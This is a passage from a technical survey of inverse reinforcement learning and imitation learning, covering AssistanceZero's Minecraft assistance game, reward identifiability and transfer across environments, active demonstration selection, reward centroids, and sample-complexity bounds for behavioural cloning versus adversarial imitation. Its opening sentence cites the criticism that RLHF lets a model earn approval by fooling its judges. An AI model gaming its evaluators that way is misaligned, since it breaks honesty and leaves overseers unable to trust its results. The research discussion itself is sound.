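Laidlaw and colleagues criticise RLHF because a model can earn approval by fooling its judges, and because training on single answers gives it little reason to ask what the user meant. They returned to cooperative IRL, now usually called an *assistance game*, in which the assistant earns the user's true reward instead of the user's approval. Their version has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier work had solved such games only with about ten or fewer.

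The game takes place in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and an assistant tries to help. The assistant can't see the plan, so it has to guess it from what the person does. Both gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed, and both lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed at this because almost every block the assistant placed early in training was wrong, so it learned to do nothing. Even a carefully tuned version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's goal from choosing actions. One neural network predicts the plan, the person's next action, the value of the situation and a good move for the assistant. A search procedure uses these predictions to look ahead, as AlphaZero does in chess. With the same simulated partner,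 AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the partner's work from 200 building actions to 158.

The assistant trained with simulated people, so the researchers needed a realistic model of how people build. They recorded five people in 18 sessions. Each person could see the plan, so these were demonstrations with a known goal, as in the approach of Shah and colleagues. They then compared three kinds of model:

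- *Rational models*, one of them noisily rational, predicted people's actions very badly. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people.
- *Behavioural cloning* predicted individual actions best, but its errors compounded, and it finished only 9% in three minutes.
- *A combination of cloning and planning* predicted actions nearly as well as cloning and finished 26%.

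Assistants trained with the rational models did worst when they worked with the other simulated partners, and those trained with the combined models did best. This is direct evidence that the usual assumption that people are rational can make a practical system perform worse, though here the combined model needed only a few recordings to do better.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained the way language models usually are. One predicted what the person would do next, and the other also imitated recordings of an expert human assistant. All three worked with the combined model of a person.

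| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a test with 16 real people, each person built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order and without knowing which assistant was which. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person removed one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

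The study didn't include full RLHF because people find it hard to judge a single small move, such as a step to the left instead of up. The game also made the goal unusually easy to define. Every plan was a fixed arrangement of blocks, the assistant had trained on similar houses, and the program could count how many blocks were wrong. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing that count with hidden software tests or a second model that knows the user's task and judges the result, though the assistant would then be only as trustworthy as those tests or that second model.

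## 2021–2026: When a learned reward is unique and works in a new environment

The main reason to learn a reward instead of copying the expert's actions is to use it where nobody has demonstrated the task. Rawat and Rust describe a test of this from the 2018 paper on adversarial IRL (AIRL), in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs after training. A policy trained with GAIL failed completely, but an agent trained on AIRL's reward found a new way to crawl.

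The original proof that AIRL recovers the true reward, up to a constant, covers only environments where each action has only one possible outcome and the reward depends on the state alone. Later researchers worked out more general conditions. Most of them assumed that the expert is exactly soft-optimal, with a known amount of randomness, which sets aside the problem of human error. Even under this assumption, unlimited demonstrations may not determine the reward.

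### One reward for every value function

Rearranging the soft Bellman equations for a soft-optimal expert gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the expert's randomness and $v$ is the soft value function. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the dynamics $p$, the discount factor $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are known, every function $v$ gives exactly one reward under which the observed policy $\pi$ is soft-optimal and $v$ is its value function. Observing the expert's policy therefore doesn't narrow down $v$.

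The terms in $v$ are potential shaping, so the behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping. An observer can't tell how much the expert likes an action for its own sake and how much for the state it leads to.

### Watching the same expert in two environments

A second environment can separate these two motives. Suppose two candidate rewards both fit the expert's behaviour in the first environment. Their difference must then be a shaping term built from some function $w$. If both also fit the same expert in a second environment, with dynamics $\tilde p$ and discount factor $\tilde\gamma$, the same difference must be a shaping term there too, built from some function $\tilde w$. Therefore, for every state and action,

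$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s').$$

Constant functions always solve these equations. Cao and colleagues call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if every solution has a constant $w$ or a constant $\tilde w$, which is what "sufficiently different" means in their theorem. The two candidate rewards then differ only by a constant, which has no effect on behaviour.

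The earlier world with states L and R passes this test when paired with its rewired version, in which the two actions in L swap effects. The actions in R do the same thing in both versions, which forces $\tilde w = w$. For "stay" in L, the equation becomes $w(L) - 0.9\,w(L) = w(L) - 0.9\,w(R)$, so $w(L) = w(R)$ and $w$ is constant. An observer who sees the expert in both versions can therefore rule out the misleading shaped reward. Watching a second expert in the original world, with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5, would also be enough.

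Demonstrations from two very different environments can still fail to identify the reward. Suppose the state of a driving task includes the weather, which no action affects and which follows the same pattern in two cities. Any function of the weather alone solves the equations, so the observer can't learn how much the driver likes sunshine, however different the streets are. This ambiguity would matter only in an environment where the agent could change the weather.

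### Nearly right in two environments, wrong in a third

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. They warn that with estimated policies, the inferred reward may be unstable if the equations are close to having an extra solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show how severe this problem can be in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

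The example has two states, A and B, and an expert who earns 1 point for each step in B. In the first environment, the next state is A with probability 75% whatever the agent does, so the expert has no reason to prefer either action and picks at random. In the second environment, the next state is A with probability 25%, except that one of the actions in A raises this probability by a small amount $\beta$.

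A learner could infer the exact opposite of the true reward, $-1$ for each step in B. This reward fits the first environment perfectly and almost fits the second. With $\beta = 0.01$, the real expert in state A avoids the worse action about 50.2% of the time, and an expert with the reversed reward would avoid it about 49.8% of the time. Telling these apart takes roughly 200,000 recorded decisions in that state. Yet the two environments are value-distinguishing for any $\beta$ above zero, so unlimited data would give the right answer.

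In a third environment, where actions have a large effect, an agent with the reversed reward falls about 4.8 points short of the best possible total. For comparison, a run spent entirely in B earns 10 points, not counting the bonus for randomness. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state doesn't help here, because the true and reversed rewards both already do.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. In each environment, the shaping terms form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a plane through the origin. Two such subspaces always share the line of constant rewards. The *second principal angle*, $\theta$, is the smallest angle between them excluding that line. If $\theta$ is zero, some change to the reward other than adding a constant is undetectable in both environments, and if $\theta$ is small, some such change is almost undetectable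 in both.

They proved that if the learned reward makes each of two experts optimal to within $\hat\varepsilon$, then in *any* environment the policy it produces loses at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C \sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

under the true reward. When $\theta$ is small, halving it makes this bound about four times as large. The number $C$ depends on the problem and can be extremely small. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and the standard entropy bonus, their formula for $1/C$ contains a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million. They acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that the bound describes the worst case, so it is more useful for showing what transfer depends on than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

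A second theorem shows that a reward learned in one environment carries over to new dynamics if they are close enough to the old ones, as measured by the *largest* principal angle between them. Even with better data from the original environment, the bound on the loss can't fall below a level that depends on this angle.

They tested the first theorem on a windy grid, where the wind sometimes pushes the agent one cell further than intended. One simulated expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength, and each gave between a thousand and a million demonstrations. They then tested the learned reward with a south wind, and on a calm grid where the actions had swapped directions. When the winds were stronger, the experts' environments differed more, and the reward transferred better to both tests.

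### Choosing where to ask for the next demonstration

A learner that can choose the environment for each demonstration can look for environments that reveal the most about the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that picks an environment from a fixed list in each round, where the expert then demonstrates the task. The aim is to keep the learner's largest loss across the list small. This approach makes sense when environments are easy to change but the expert's time is scarce. A robotics lab, for instance, can easily change the weight of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

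They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $w$. The *information* that environment $P$ provides is the curvature of the expert's best achievable soft value as the weights change:

$$\mathcal{H}_P(w) = \nabla^2_w V^*_P(w)$$

This is a matrix with one row and column per feature. Its size in a given direction measures how strongly the expert's behaviour would change if the weights moved in that direction. If the size is zero, demonstrations in $P$ provide no information about that change in the weights, because the change either is potential shaping or affects only unreachable states.

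In the earlier commuting example, the choice between 10 minutes with 1 hill and 12 minutes with 3 hills revealed only the sum of the driver's weights on a minute and a hill. Suppose the two weights are equal and the driver takes the faster route 80% of the time. In a second town, the choice is between 14 minutes with 1 hill and 12 minutes with 3 hills, which reveals only the difference between the weights, and the driver takes each route half the time. For steps of length 1 in the weights, each trip in the first town provides 1.28 units of information about the sum, and each trip in the second provides 2 units about the difference.

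To choose the next environment, the learner compares what each one offers with what it already has. Let $\mathcal{H}_k$ be the total information from the first $k$ rounds. The *information gain* of $P$ is the largest ratio between the two over all directions $u$ that any environment on the list can reveal:

$$g_k(P) = \max_u \frac{u^\top \mathcal{H}_P\, u}{u^\top \mathcal{H}_k\, u}$$

After ten trips in the first town and one in the second, another trip would gain $1.28/12.8 = 0.1$ in the first town and $2/2 = 1$ in the second, so the learner chooses the second town next. If the list had nine towns like the first and one like the second, visiting them in turn would use only 10 of 100 trips to learn the difference between the costs. Choosing by information gain would use about 50.

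The information depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know. The algorithm therefore has two phases:

1. *Warm-up.* Visit every environment in turn until the estimated weights are accurate enough to give reliable estimates of the information.
2. *Active phase.* In each round, go to the environment with the largest estimated gain, collect demonstrations there and estimate the weights again.

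Villin and colleagues proved that, after a long enough warm-up, the loss in each environment is at most a small multiple of its information gain, with the multiple depending on the accuracy of the weights. They also showed that the active phase reduces all the gains together. After $n$ rounds, the largest loss in any listed environment falls as $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about twice as many demonstrations. The number of listed environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. The guarantee requires the warm-up to take at most half the rounds. In an unlisted environment, an extra loss can remain if behaviour there depends on some part of the reward that can't be learned from any listed environment.

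One set of experiments used random decision problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from ten training environments or, for single-environment methods, from one of them. The experimenters then measured each method's worst loss over 1,000 new environments. In "evenly diverse" sets of training environments, rewards transferred poorly between every pair, while in "unevenly diverse" sets some pairs were much more alike than others.

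| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (an earlier active method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

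The figures are losses multiplied by 100. Active choice helped most when the environments differed unevenly, because some demonstrations were much more useful than others. It gave no advantage when all the training environments provided the same information about the reward. Behavioural cloning did better than IRL when both learned from one environment, so a reward learned in a single environment can transfer worse than a copied policy, even when the expert is modelled perfectly.

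The largest saving came in a maze task with 100 layouts and three goals of unknown value. Without the warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of visiting the mazes in turn with 100, but the theorem doesn't cover this version. The warm-up took a third of the demonstrations, and the version that included it caught up after about 60. Villin and colleagues conclude that the warm-up is longer than necessary. They can't compute the length that the theory requires, because it depends on the unknown weights.

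The learner often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave open space, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another.

These results depend on an expert who behaves exactly as the model assumes. The simulated experts were soft-optimal with the same amount of randomness the learner assumed, and the learner knew the dynamics of every environment. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of features did no harm because every state and action had its own feature, which is possible only in small problems. If the expert deviates from the model, for example because the learner has assumed the wrong amount of randomness, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. Real people in an impossible maze might also give up or keep trying the same wall instead of wandering at random.

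### Averaging over the feasible rewards

Often nobody can choose the environment, so the learner has to work with the demonstrations it has. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing approaches into three groups. The first group picks any reward that fits the demonstrations and relies on it being right. The second optimises for the worst-case reward that fits, which can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. The third, which includes Bayesian IRL, minimises the average loss over all the rewards that fit.

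An average needs weights. Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior gives equal weight to every reward between $-1$ and 1, which sounds neutral. But Lazzati and Metelli proved that it can make some policies more probable than others before the expert has done anything. They instead put limits on the values that a reward produces, choosing the limits so that every policy the expert might show gets an equal share of the allowed rewards. The average of the allowed rewards that fit the expert is the *reward centroid*, and it has a simple formula:

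- For an expert who always takes the best action, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there.
- For a soft-optimal expert, it is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, up to rescaling.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid in a new environment, even with added constraints such as a cost budget, gives the policy with the smallest average loss over the allowed rewards that fit. They also prove that, in the original environment, the best policy under the centroid is also best under the true reward if the model of the expert is right. The learner can estimate the centroid from demonstrations alone. For an expert who always takes the best action and visits 100 states, each with at least a 10% chance per run, about 76 sufficiently long demonstrations give the exact centroid with 95% probability.

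A small average loss doesn't rule out a large loss under the true reward. In the world with L and R, the expert moves from L to R and then stays, so the centroid gives 1 point for "move" in L and 1 point for "stay" in R. After the rewiring, "move" keeps the agent in L. Repeating it forever earns $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ points under the centroid, while going to R and staying there earns 9. The agent therefore remains in L and collects no true reward.

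Lazzati and Metelli's own simulations show the same tendency. When they reversed the effects of the arrow actions on a grid, agents using the centroid as their reward tried to repeat the expert's actions as far as possible. This is a reasonable default if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if the actions were only a means of reaching a destination.

### Predictions that don't need a unique reward

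The reward $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is more useful when the dynamics stay the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) proves that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, because shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount. For the commuter who takes the 10-minute route 80% of the time and the 12-minute route 20% of the time, the rewards for the two routes differ by $\log 0.8 - \log 0.2 = \log 4$. This matches the true difference when each minute of travel lowers the true reward by $\log 2$. An analyst can therefore compare policies the expert never followed, without knowing the true reward. The paper also shows how to compute confidence intervals for these comparisons when flexible machine-learning models estimate the expert's policy and the dynamics.

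Economists have worked out which other predictions hold for every reward that fits. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) builds on earlier results about two kinds of change. If a policy adds a fixed, known amount to some payoffs, the predicted behaviour is the same for every reward that fits. This is because two rewards that differ only by shaping still differ only by shaping after the same bonus is added to both. If the dynamics change, the predictions generally depend on which reward is used, because the shaping terms cancel only under the old dynamics.

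Kalouptsidi and colleagues extended the analysis to almost any change in the model. Removing an option leaves behaviour predictable, at least if no states are removed with it. Percentage changes in payoffs usually make behaviour unpredictable, because a 20% cut in a cost saves more under a reward in which that cost is higher. Restricting the form of the payoffs can make more predictions possible, including most published ones about changes in market volatility, but only if the restrictions are correct. Predicting how much people gain or lose is harder, and can fail even when their behaviour is predictable.

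They illustrate the problem with firms that enter and leave a market. Economists can't separate the cost of entering, the fixed cost of operating and the money a firm recovers when it closes using observed behaviour alone, so they usually set one of these to zero. If they set the fixed cost to zero when it is positive, operating looks more profitable than it is. The estimated entry costs must then be high to explain why more firms don't enter, and the estimated closing payments must be high to explain why some leave. The model fits the data perfectly but exaggerates the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs. Setting the closing payment to zero instead can even reverse the direction of the predicted effect.

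The same thing happened with real data on American farmland. An earlier model of owners' decisions to plant crops had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated those costs from land resale prices and rejected the assumption that they were zero. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in different directions to an increase in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

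## 2020–2026: How many demonstrations each approach needs

When the dynamics stay the same, a learner can copy the expert directly through behavioral cloning (BC), so inferring a reward first is worthwhile only if it saves data or improves performance. Theorists have worked out since 2020 how much data each approach needs, and the comparison depends on whether the data are demonstrations or environment interactions. IRL can need far fewer demonstrations than BC when a short list of candidate rewards includes the expert's, though this advantage can disappear if the learner has to match the expert very closely. IRL also needs many environment interactions unless the dynamics are supplied, while BC needs none. Even unlimited demonstrations may not be enough to recover the reward itself.

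### Unseen states and the horizon

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how well BC performs in a simple setting. There are $S$ states, each run lasts $H$ steps, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the expert may follow a different rule at every step. BC copies the expert's action wherever the $N$ demonstrations show one and acts arbitrarily elsewhere.

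For a deterministic expert, the loss is easy to bound. Until BC first reaches a state that the recordings don't cover, it behaves exactly like the expert. At any given step, the chance of reaching such a state is less than $S/N$. Since errors can compound from any of the $H$ steps, at a cost of up to $H$, the expected loss is at most about

$$\frac{S H^2}{N}.$$

With 1,000 states and 100 steps, keeping the loss below a tenth of the maximum total reward takes about a million demonstrations, ignoring constant factors.

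Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, without knowing the dynamics, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This holds even if the learner can ask the expert for advice during its own runs, as DAgger does. The learner doesn't know what the expert would do in a state that no run has reached, or where each action from that state leads.

Knowing the dynamics does help. Their algorithm Mimic-MD copies the expert in states the recordings cover. Elsewhere, it plans a policy that visits states about as often as the expert did. For a deterministic expert, this reduces the loss to $SH^{3/2}/N$, so a task with 100 steps needs a tenth as many demonstrations. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved that no algorithm can improve on the factor $H^{3/2}$ in general.

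They also found that it helps to assume the expert is optimal, as IRL usually does. In worlds with three states and a reward only at the end of the run, an algorithm that uses this assumption reaches a loss of about $1/N$ with $N$ demonstrations, whatever the horizon $H$. Without the assumption, no algorithm can reliably reach a loss as low as $\sqrt{H}/N$. At least in these worlds, the assumption can therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed, provided it is true.

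### Log loss and the length of a run

A different rule for every step is an unusual way to describe an expert. Most practical systems use one neural network for the whole run. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed BC for any set $\Pi$ of candidate policies. They trained it with *log loss*, the usual maximum-likelihood objective. For a deterministic expert, $n$ demonstrations and a total reward between 0 and $R$ per run, they proved that

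$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the learned one. The horizon doesn't appear in the bound.

When all the candidates are deterministic, a short argument shows why:

1. Log loss gives an infinite penalty to a candidate that contradicts even one recorded action, so BC picks a candidate that agrees with every demonstration.
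2. Suppose a candidate would disagree with the expert at some point in a share $p$ of the expert's runs. It agrees with all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Adding this up over all $|\Pi|$ candidates shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, BC picks one whose $p$ is at most $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.
3. Given the same luck, the learner and the expert produce identical runs until they first disagree. The learner's own runs therefore contain a disagreement exactly as often as the expert's runs do. Each such run costs at most $R$.

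The older analysis bounded the share of individual steps that contain an error, then multiplied by the horizon. Counting whole runs instead avoids that multiplication. Foster and colleagues' full proof uses a distance between probability distributions, so it also covers candidates that act at random.

The loss bound is independent of the horizon only under three conditions. First, the total reward must stay bounded as runs get longer. If every step can earn 1, then $R = H$ and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, rather than its square. Second, the expert's policy must be among the candidates. The linear policy that kept falling off the kart track in the DAgger experiment probably failed this condition. Third, the number of candidates must not grow with the horizon. If the expert may use a different rule at each of 100 steps, $\log|\Pi|$ is 100 times larger, and the bound again agrees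 with Rajaraman and colleagues' result.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the candidates, no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor, even when the dynamics are known and the expert answers questions. DAgger can still help when each step has its own rule and mistakes are easy to recover from.

They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider by varying the length of the runs while keeping the total reward on the same scale. As the runs got longer, the loss for a given number of demonstrations stayed about the same for the robot and fell slightly in BeamRider.

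The guarantee can fail when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a proof that a learner trained with log loss can't imitate a deterministic expert with continuous actions under deterministic dynamics. Two steering rules that differ by a hundredth of a degree disagree at every step, so the number of disagreements doesn't measure how well the learner drives.

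Experts who act at random can also require more data. Suppose button A pays 1, button B pays 0, and the expert presses A 60% of the time. BC has to estimate that 60%, and the typical error of an estimate from $n$ demonstrations is $\sqrt{0.24/n}$. Getting within one percentage point takes about 2,400 demonstrations. For random experts, Foster and colleagues' bound is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

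where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect the total reward. It is 0.24 in this example. If both buttons paid the same, it would be zero, because an error in the 60% would do no harm. An optimal expert therefore never causes the slower rate, even by choosing at random among equally good actions.

Rajaraman and colleagues had found that BC's loss falls almost as fast as $1/N$ even for random experts. Their result averages over all the recordings the expert might have produced, so the errors from pressing A too often and too rarely cancel out. Foster and colleagues' bound, however, has to hold for nearly every set of recordings.

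### Counting policies and counting rewards

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared these results with a guarantee for their own algorithm, MB-AIL. In each round MB-AIL does the following:

1. It runs the current policy once and adds the run to its data.
2. It updates the reward to favour the expert over the learner's policies so far.
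3. It finds the models of the dynamics that fit the data well, and picks the policy that could do best under the new reward in any of them.

MB-AIL uses the demonstrations only to estimate how much reward the expert earns under each candidate reward function. The number of demonstrations it needs therefore depends on the size of the set of candidate reward functions, $\mathcal R$, whereas the number BC needs depends on the size of the set of candidate policies, $\Pi$. The table shows how many demonstrations each method needs for a loss of at most $\epsilon$ when the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1. It omits constants and minor logarithmic factors, and uses $L_\Pi = \log|\Pi|$ and $L_R = \log|\mathcal R|$.

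| Expert's choices | Dynamics | BC | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | $L_\Pi/\epsilon$ | $L_R/\epsilon$ |
| Deterministic | Random | $L_\Pi/\epsilon$ | $\sigma^2 L_R/\epsilon^2$ |
| Random | Deterministic or random | $\sigma^2 L_\Pi/\epsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2 L_R/\epsilon^2$ |

The second row shows a disadvantage of IRL. BC only has to match the expert's actions, which the dynamics don't affect. Adversarial imitation has to estimate the expert's average return, and random dynamics make that estimate noisier. For BC, the variance $\sigma^2$ counts only the randomness in the expert's choices, while for adversarial imitation it also includes the randomness in the dynamics.

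Take a deterministic expert in a world with random dynamics, 1,000 states and 4 actions. There are $4^{1000}$ deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, so $L_\Pi$ is about 1,386. Suppose the reward has 10 weights and each can take 10 values. That gives $10^{10}$ rewards, so $L_R$ is about 23. Setting $\sigma^2$ to 1 gives:

| Permitted loss | BC | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
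| 0.1 | 13,900 | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 139,000 | 230,000 |

The two formulas give the same number of demonstrations at a loss of about 0.017. Adversarial imitation needs fewer demonstrations above that loss, and behavioral cloning (BC) needs fewer below it.

These figures are upper bounds, so either method may succeed with far fewer demonstrations. The crossing point is also uncertain, because adversarial imitation's figures leave out constants that could be large. BC's figures are close to a real guarantee, since the short argument for deterministic policies has no hidden constant. But setting $\sigma^2$ to 1 is too pessimistic for adversarial imitation, because a total between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above a quarter. With that variance, it would need about 580 and 57,600 demonstrations, and BC would need fewer only at losses below about 0.004.

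The result also depends heavily on the sets of candidate policies and candidate rewards. If the designer could narrow the expert's policy down to 1,000 candidates, $L_\Pi$ would be 6.9, and BC would need about 70 demonstrations for a loss of 0.1. If the designer already knows the reward, adversarial imitation becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

Li and colleagues' experiments are weaker evidence than their theorems. With 64 demonstrations of the simulated Humanoid task, MB-AIL nearly matched the expert while BC reached only 6% of the expert's score. But Ren and colleagues had found that BC could match the expert with 64 demonstrations on such benchmarks, so Li and colleagues may have tuned BC poorly.

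The large saving in the example comes from assuming that the expert's goal is one of $10^{10}$ rewards, and BC can use that assumption too if the learner knows the dynamics. The learner can compute the best policy for each reward and use those policies as BC's candidates. If the expert follows one of them, $L_\Pi$ falls to 23. The bound for BC is then about 230 demonstrations for a loss of 0.1 and 2,300 for a loss of 0.01, fewer than in either column. But listing the candidates this way requires solving ten billion planning problems.

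### Where likelihood and IRL coincide

Fitting a reward by choosing the one whose policy makes the expert's actions most probable is called maximum-likelihood IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compared it with *min-max IRL*, the approach behind maximum-causal-entropy IRL and GAIL, which looks for a reward under which the expert falls least short of the best possible total. Both model the expert as soft-optimal. For a single run, the two losses are related by

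$$J^*(r) - \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \text{luck} = -\beta\sum_t \log \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $J^*(r)$ is the best achievable total under reward $r$, including a bonus of strength $\beta$ for randomness, and $\pi_r$ is the policy that achieves it. The first two terms are the min-max loss, and the right-hand side is $\beta$ times the likelihood loss. The *luck* term adds up how far each next state's value was above or below its average.

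When every action's outcome is certain, the luck term is zero and the two methods choose the same reward. When outcomes are random, the luck term averages out over unlimited demonstrations but not over a few. In the level-crossing example, the shortcut takes 10 or 30 minutes with equal chance. If the crossing is open on four of five recorded trips, they average 14 minutes instead of the expected 20. Min-max IRL uses the recorded minutes, so it would infer too strong a dislike of long journeys. Maximum-likelihood IRL uses only the commuter's choices, so the lucky trips don't skew its estimate.

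BC is a special case of min-max IRL. If the candidate rewards are the functions $\beta\log\pi(a \mid s)$, one for each policy $\pi$ that BC considers, the two methods give the same answer for any dynamics and any set of demonstrations. They can therefore need different amounts of data only if IRL uses a different set of candidate rewards.

For rewards with $d$ weights, earlier guarantees for IRL had errors that fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that for min-max IRL with enough demonstrations, the squared error in the weights and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's runs and the learner's both fall as $1/n$. With deterministic dynamics and a correct model of the expert, the KL divergence is about $d/(2n)$ on average for large $n$, or 0.05 with 10 weights and 100 demonstrations.

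By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.05 means that the learner loses at most $\sqrt{0.05/2}$, or 16%, of the range of possible total rewards. Reducing this limit to 1% would take 25,000 demonstrations. The $1/n$ rate is consistent with the $1/\epsilon^2$ in the table for random experts because the two results measure error differently.

In the same deterministic setting, no method can estimate the weights more than a constant factor better. The measure of weight error counts a mistake more heavily the more it would change behaviour, so a weight that hardly affects behaviour in the recorded environment can be far off even when the measured error is small. If some combination of weights has no effect on behaviour, such as the difference between the weights on minutes and hills in the two-road example, the result applies only to the other combinations.

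BC has the same $d/n$ rate when the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities are a weighted sum of $d$ features, up to a constant in each state. Leaving computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore recommend IRL when a reward with few weights explains the expert but the policy itself is hard to describe, and BC when the policy is simple but no candidate reward produces it. For example, IRL probably suits a driver who trades off speed, safety and comfort in heavy traffic, while BC may suit one who follows a fixed rule, such as braking whenever the gap falls below two seconds.

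When the true reward is one of the candidates, IRL can also limit the learner's loss under that reward directly, without having to reproduce the expert's whole distribution over runs.

When the dynamics are random, min-max IRL may need more demonstrations than $d$ alone suggests, because of the luck term. Maximum-likelihood IRL would probably not need the extra demonstrations, but its loss can have several local minima, so an algorithm may stop at the wrong reward. Nobody yet knows whether any method can avoid both problems with a practical amount of computation. All these results assume that the learner can compute the best policy for each reward, which requires access to the dynamics.

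### The trials that BC avoids

If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, it has to learn them from trials. Li and colleagues collected the known upper bounds, again for a total reward between 0 and 1. OPT-AIL, an earlier algorithm, learns value functions instead of a model of the dynamics. The bounds for MB-TAIL and BC both assume a finite set of states and a deterministic expert.

| Method | Demonstrations | Learner's own runs |
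|---|---|---|
| BC | $HS/\epsilon$ | 0 |
| MB-TAIL | $\sqrt{H}\,S/\epsilon$ | $HS^2A/\epsilon^2$ |
| OPT-AIL | $L_R/\epsilon^2$ | $H^2 d_E (L_R + L_Q)/\epsilon^2$ |
| MB-AIL | $\sigma^2 L_R/\epsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2 d_E L_P/\epsilon^2$ |

$A$ is the number of actions, and $L_Q$ and $L_P$ are the logarithms of the numbers of candidate value functions and candidate models. The factor $d_E$ measures how hard the environment is to explore. Roughly, it is the longest series of trials in which every trial can still reveal something new.

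With 1,000 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and a permitted loss of 0.1, the first two rows give a million demonstrations for BC and 100,000 for MB-TAIL. But MB-TAIL also needs 40 billion runs of its own, about 44,000 for each demonstration it saves. These are worst-case formulas without their constants, so they show how the number of demonstrations and runs grows, not how many a real system would need.

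Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of trials. It is proportional to $e^{-N}$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, so ten demonstrations divide it by about 22,000. By the same theorem, a learner needs at least on the order of $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations, which would bring the lower bound on trials almost to zero unless the variance is tiny. This is expected, since BC can succeed without any trials. The theorem therefore gives little support for the claim that a learner with enough demonstrations must also practise.

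*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that a short list of rewards doesn't remove the need for data. It proves that learning can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of states, even when runs last only two steps and the learner knows the reward exactly. In each round, the learner makes its own run and may ask the expert what to do.

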